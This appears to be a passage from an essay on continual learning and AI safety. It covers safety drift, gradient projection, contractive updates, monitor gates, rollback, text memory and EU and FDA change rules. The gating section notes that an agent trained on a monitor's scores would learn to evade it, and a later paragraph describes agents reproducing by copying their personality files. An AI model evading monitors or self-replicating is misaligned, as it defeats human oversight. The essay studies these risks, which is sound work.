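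Selection slowed the loss of safety but didn't prevent it. Before this training, harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5 about 2% of the time and against Llama about 3%. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points for Llama, partly because safety changed from stage to stage. The method needed 51% more computation. Compared with training without protection, task scores were about the same for Llama and two to four points higher for the Qwen models. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models safer still but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

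Developers can also restrict the direction of each update, as Lin and colleagues did. If *g* is the gradient and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to protect, the trainer uses

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

which removes the part of the update that lies in those directions. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the trainer uses (0, 4).

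*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to protect general abilities during safety training. The average gain across tests of safety and general ability rose from 33.98% to 42.74% in a Qwen model and from 19.74% to 32.98% in a Llama model. The rule guarantees protection only for very small steps, so the trainer has to recalculate the protected directions periodically.

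Continual learning needs the reverse, protecting alignment while the model learns new tasks. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that restricts updates to directions with almost no effect on a model's answers to harmful prompts, and reports negligible extra computation. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a similar restriction on adapters. Both methods need a collection of harmful prompts to identify which directions to protect. Such prompts are available for refusals, but no comparable collection exists for motives.

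### Contractive updates, gates and rollback

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems whose updates are easier to predict in the first place. An update rule is contractive if it brings any two states closer together when they have the same experience:

distance after the update ≤ c × distance before it, where c is less than 1

If c is 0.9, a difference between two copies shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size in 22 updates, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. Small errors in measuring the starting state also shrink, and two copies with the same experience can't settle into different states.

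The drawback of a contractive rule is that the system forgets. An assistant that a programmer warned in January about the date module differs from one that never got the warning, and the rule shrinks that difference too. When c is 0.9, less than a tenth of the lesson would remain after 22 updates unless someone repeated it. Contraction also doesn't make two firms' assistants alike if the firms give them different work. If different experience pushes the two apart by up to *d* at each update, the gap can grow to d/(1 − c), or ten times *d* for the same c. The system could also converge on a bad state.

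A system's predictability also depends on what it seeks out. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect a curious system to be more sensitive to small differences, but also to visit states that testers might otherwise never see. A system that tries to avoid surprises should be steadier but could get stuck in a bad state.

A gate controls when learning can take effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting a system accumulate experience only over the period for which forecasts are reliable. They also propose "circuit-breakers" that pause or reverse learning if monitors can no longer predict where it is heading. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a gated cycle in which a robot records its successes, its failures and the times a person had to take over. Engineers then identify what it can't do, collect data on those gaps, train a new version offline and test it before release.

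Keeping a model fixed between releases restores the conditions under which ordinary evaluations work. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a test of a fixed model remains valid until the next separate update, when evaluators can test again. But the system can't adapt between releases. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that deployed systems should instead decide when and how to update without human intervention. It compares this with periodic retraining, in which performance follows a sawtooth pattern. A system that chooses its own updates is much harder to audit, because nobody knows in advance when to test it.

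A gate can also apply to individual outputs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a system that learns from an output only if a monitor approves it, and predicts that this would reduce capability only slightly. The agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, because that would train it to get past the monitor. A monitor with fixed weights and little access to the agent's memories is easier to trust, but it has less information than the agent it is checking.

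Rollback requires the developer to keep earlier versions, which could become too expensive if there are many and each has a large memory. Rolling back also removes good lessons along with bad ones. If the payroll firm finds a problem in June and restores the March version, it loses three months of corrections. The firm would also have to clean up any shared memory separately.

### Repeating the character training

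A developer could keep correcting drift instead of trying to prevent it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies might require a small amount of character training every day before redeploying an updated model. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites an earlier two-stage experiment in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. In deployment, task training always comes after the original safety training, but daily character training would add a stage after the task training.

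It would also stop character training from becoming a shrinking share of what the model has learned. If 5% of each day's training concerns character, that share stays at 5% however long the system runs. If character training happens only before release, its share falls towards zero as other training accumulates.

Continual learning could also let developers correct misbehavior faster. If a model misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could retrain it for that situation, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. But a method that teaches new skills well won't necessarily teach values well. Daily training also uses computing power, and we don't know how much a job with bad incentives would require.

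### Keeping what the system learns in plain language

If an agent learns by writing text, a filter can examine what the agent kept, which may be much less than everything it saw. This matters when someone tries to corrupt an agent one harmless-looking message at a time.

Readable memory has a security disadvantage. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses the possibility of agents reproducing by copying the files that define their personality and starting new agents with them. If everything an agent has learned is in such files, it can pass that learning on without stealing any weights. The essay still describes shared memories that nobody can read as the greater danger.

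The larger question is whether an agent that learns this way would be good enough at its job. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by the writer HunterJay, argues that text is enough for most practical work. After each task, the agent writes short notes that it will always see, together with longer documentation that it can look up. HunterJay imagines a model with room for a million tokens. Half of that is for the current task, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the space lasts

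500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At 1,000 tokens a day, the space for notes would last more than a year. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

HunterJay thinks memory used to work badly because writing good notes is hard. The model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know, and which parts of that would be useful. Developers could train this skill by having one copy write notes, giving them to other copies, and rewarding the notes according to how well those copies do on a set of tasks. Some tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. Storing lessons in text also has commercial advantages. Separate weights for every customer would need retraining whenever a new model came out, and would be less efficient to run together.

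However, HunterJay's training method penalises long notes, and he acknowledges that this might make them dense and hard to read. Making text memory competitive could therefore make it harder to audit. An audit of one model and its notes also wouldn't cover a new model given the same notes.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that notes can replace learning in the weights. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent twenty years learning to think differently.

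Byrnes proposes a test in which developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A language model has a fixed number of layers to build up these ideas before it produces each token, and it then has to start again from the text, including its own notes. Unlike a student who has changed by the time she rereads her notes, the model still has the same weights.

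Byrnes uses "open-ended learning" to mean something like humanity's invention of one new field after another over thousands of years. He believes that language models can't do this at all, but thinks that if he is wrong, they would need continual changes to their weights to do it.

A commenter replies that writing gets around the limit on layers, because a model can work out an idea, write an explanation suited to the way it reads, and build on that explanation later. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do this well. They add that automating AI research may need few new concepts, since there is so much left to try with existing ones. Byrnes answers that an explanation is just more text in the context window, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model quickly enough.

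Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote the post in March 2026. Part of his evidence was that mathematicians hadn't seen language models come up with useful new concepts. AI systems have since proved several famous open conjectures, which weakens that evidence, although a proof can succeed by combining existing concepts.

Learning in the weights has problems too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on invented facts and tracked those facts through 20 to 100 later additions. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but were much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4. Writing the fact in a note avoids that training, which is a practical advantage for the kind of work HunterJay has in mind.

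HunterJay and Byrnes could both be right, because most jobs don't require inventing a new field. Readable, tightly limited learning might be enough for the payroll assistant, while systems doing the hardest research would need changes to their weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says it is plausible that companies would keep such systems mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them. But if freely available models learned without limits and were much more capable, other developers would face pressure to drop their own limits.

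### What the law treats as a new system

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, re-testing depends partly on whether the provider planned for a change. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

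Under the Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider decided on them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Providers of these systems must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This kind of feedback can make identical copies of a system diverge.

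The original text applied most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold. The payroll firm's coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk and so would probably fall outside these rules.

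In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could get permission to retrain a tumour-detection program on new scans, as long as each version meets an agreed level of accuracy. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same for every device or differ between hospitals.

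This works well when the manufacturer can specify both the change and the test. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list what it will learn from its users. A plan broad enough to cover everything the assistant might learn would also permit harmful changes.

Neither the European rules nor the American plans require a test of motivation. The European rules cover matters such as accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and risks to people's health and rights, while the American plans cover whether a device remains safe and effective. An assistant that asks questions to find out what a programmer meant could satisfy either set of requirements, and so could one that asks questions to avoid a bad score. An unplanned update that replaced the first motive with the second wouldn't be a substantial modification under the AI Act unless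 it also affected compliance or the system's purpose.

Continual learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, gives the example of a developer that takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to detect or prevent it. The developer has the expertise to do so but no longer has full control.

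Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for rules that apply to individual copies of a model, or for limits on how developers let their models change. Monitoring each copy could reveal a lot about its users, because a record of what an assistant has learned includes some of what they have said and done.
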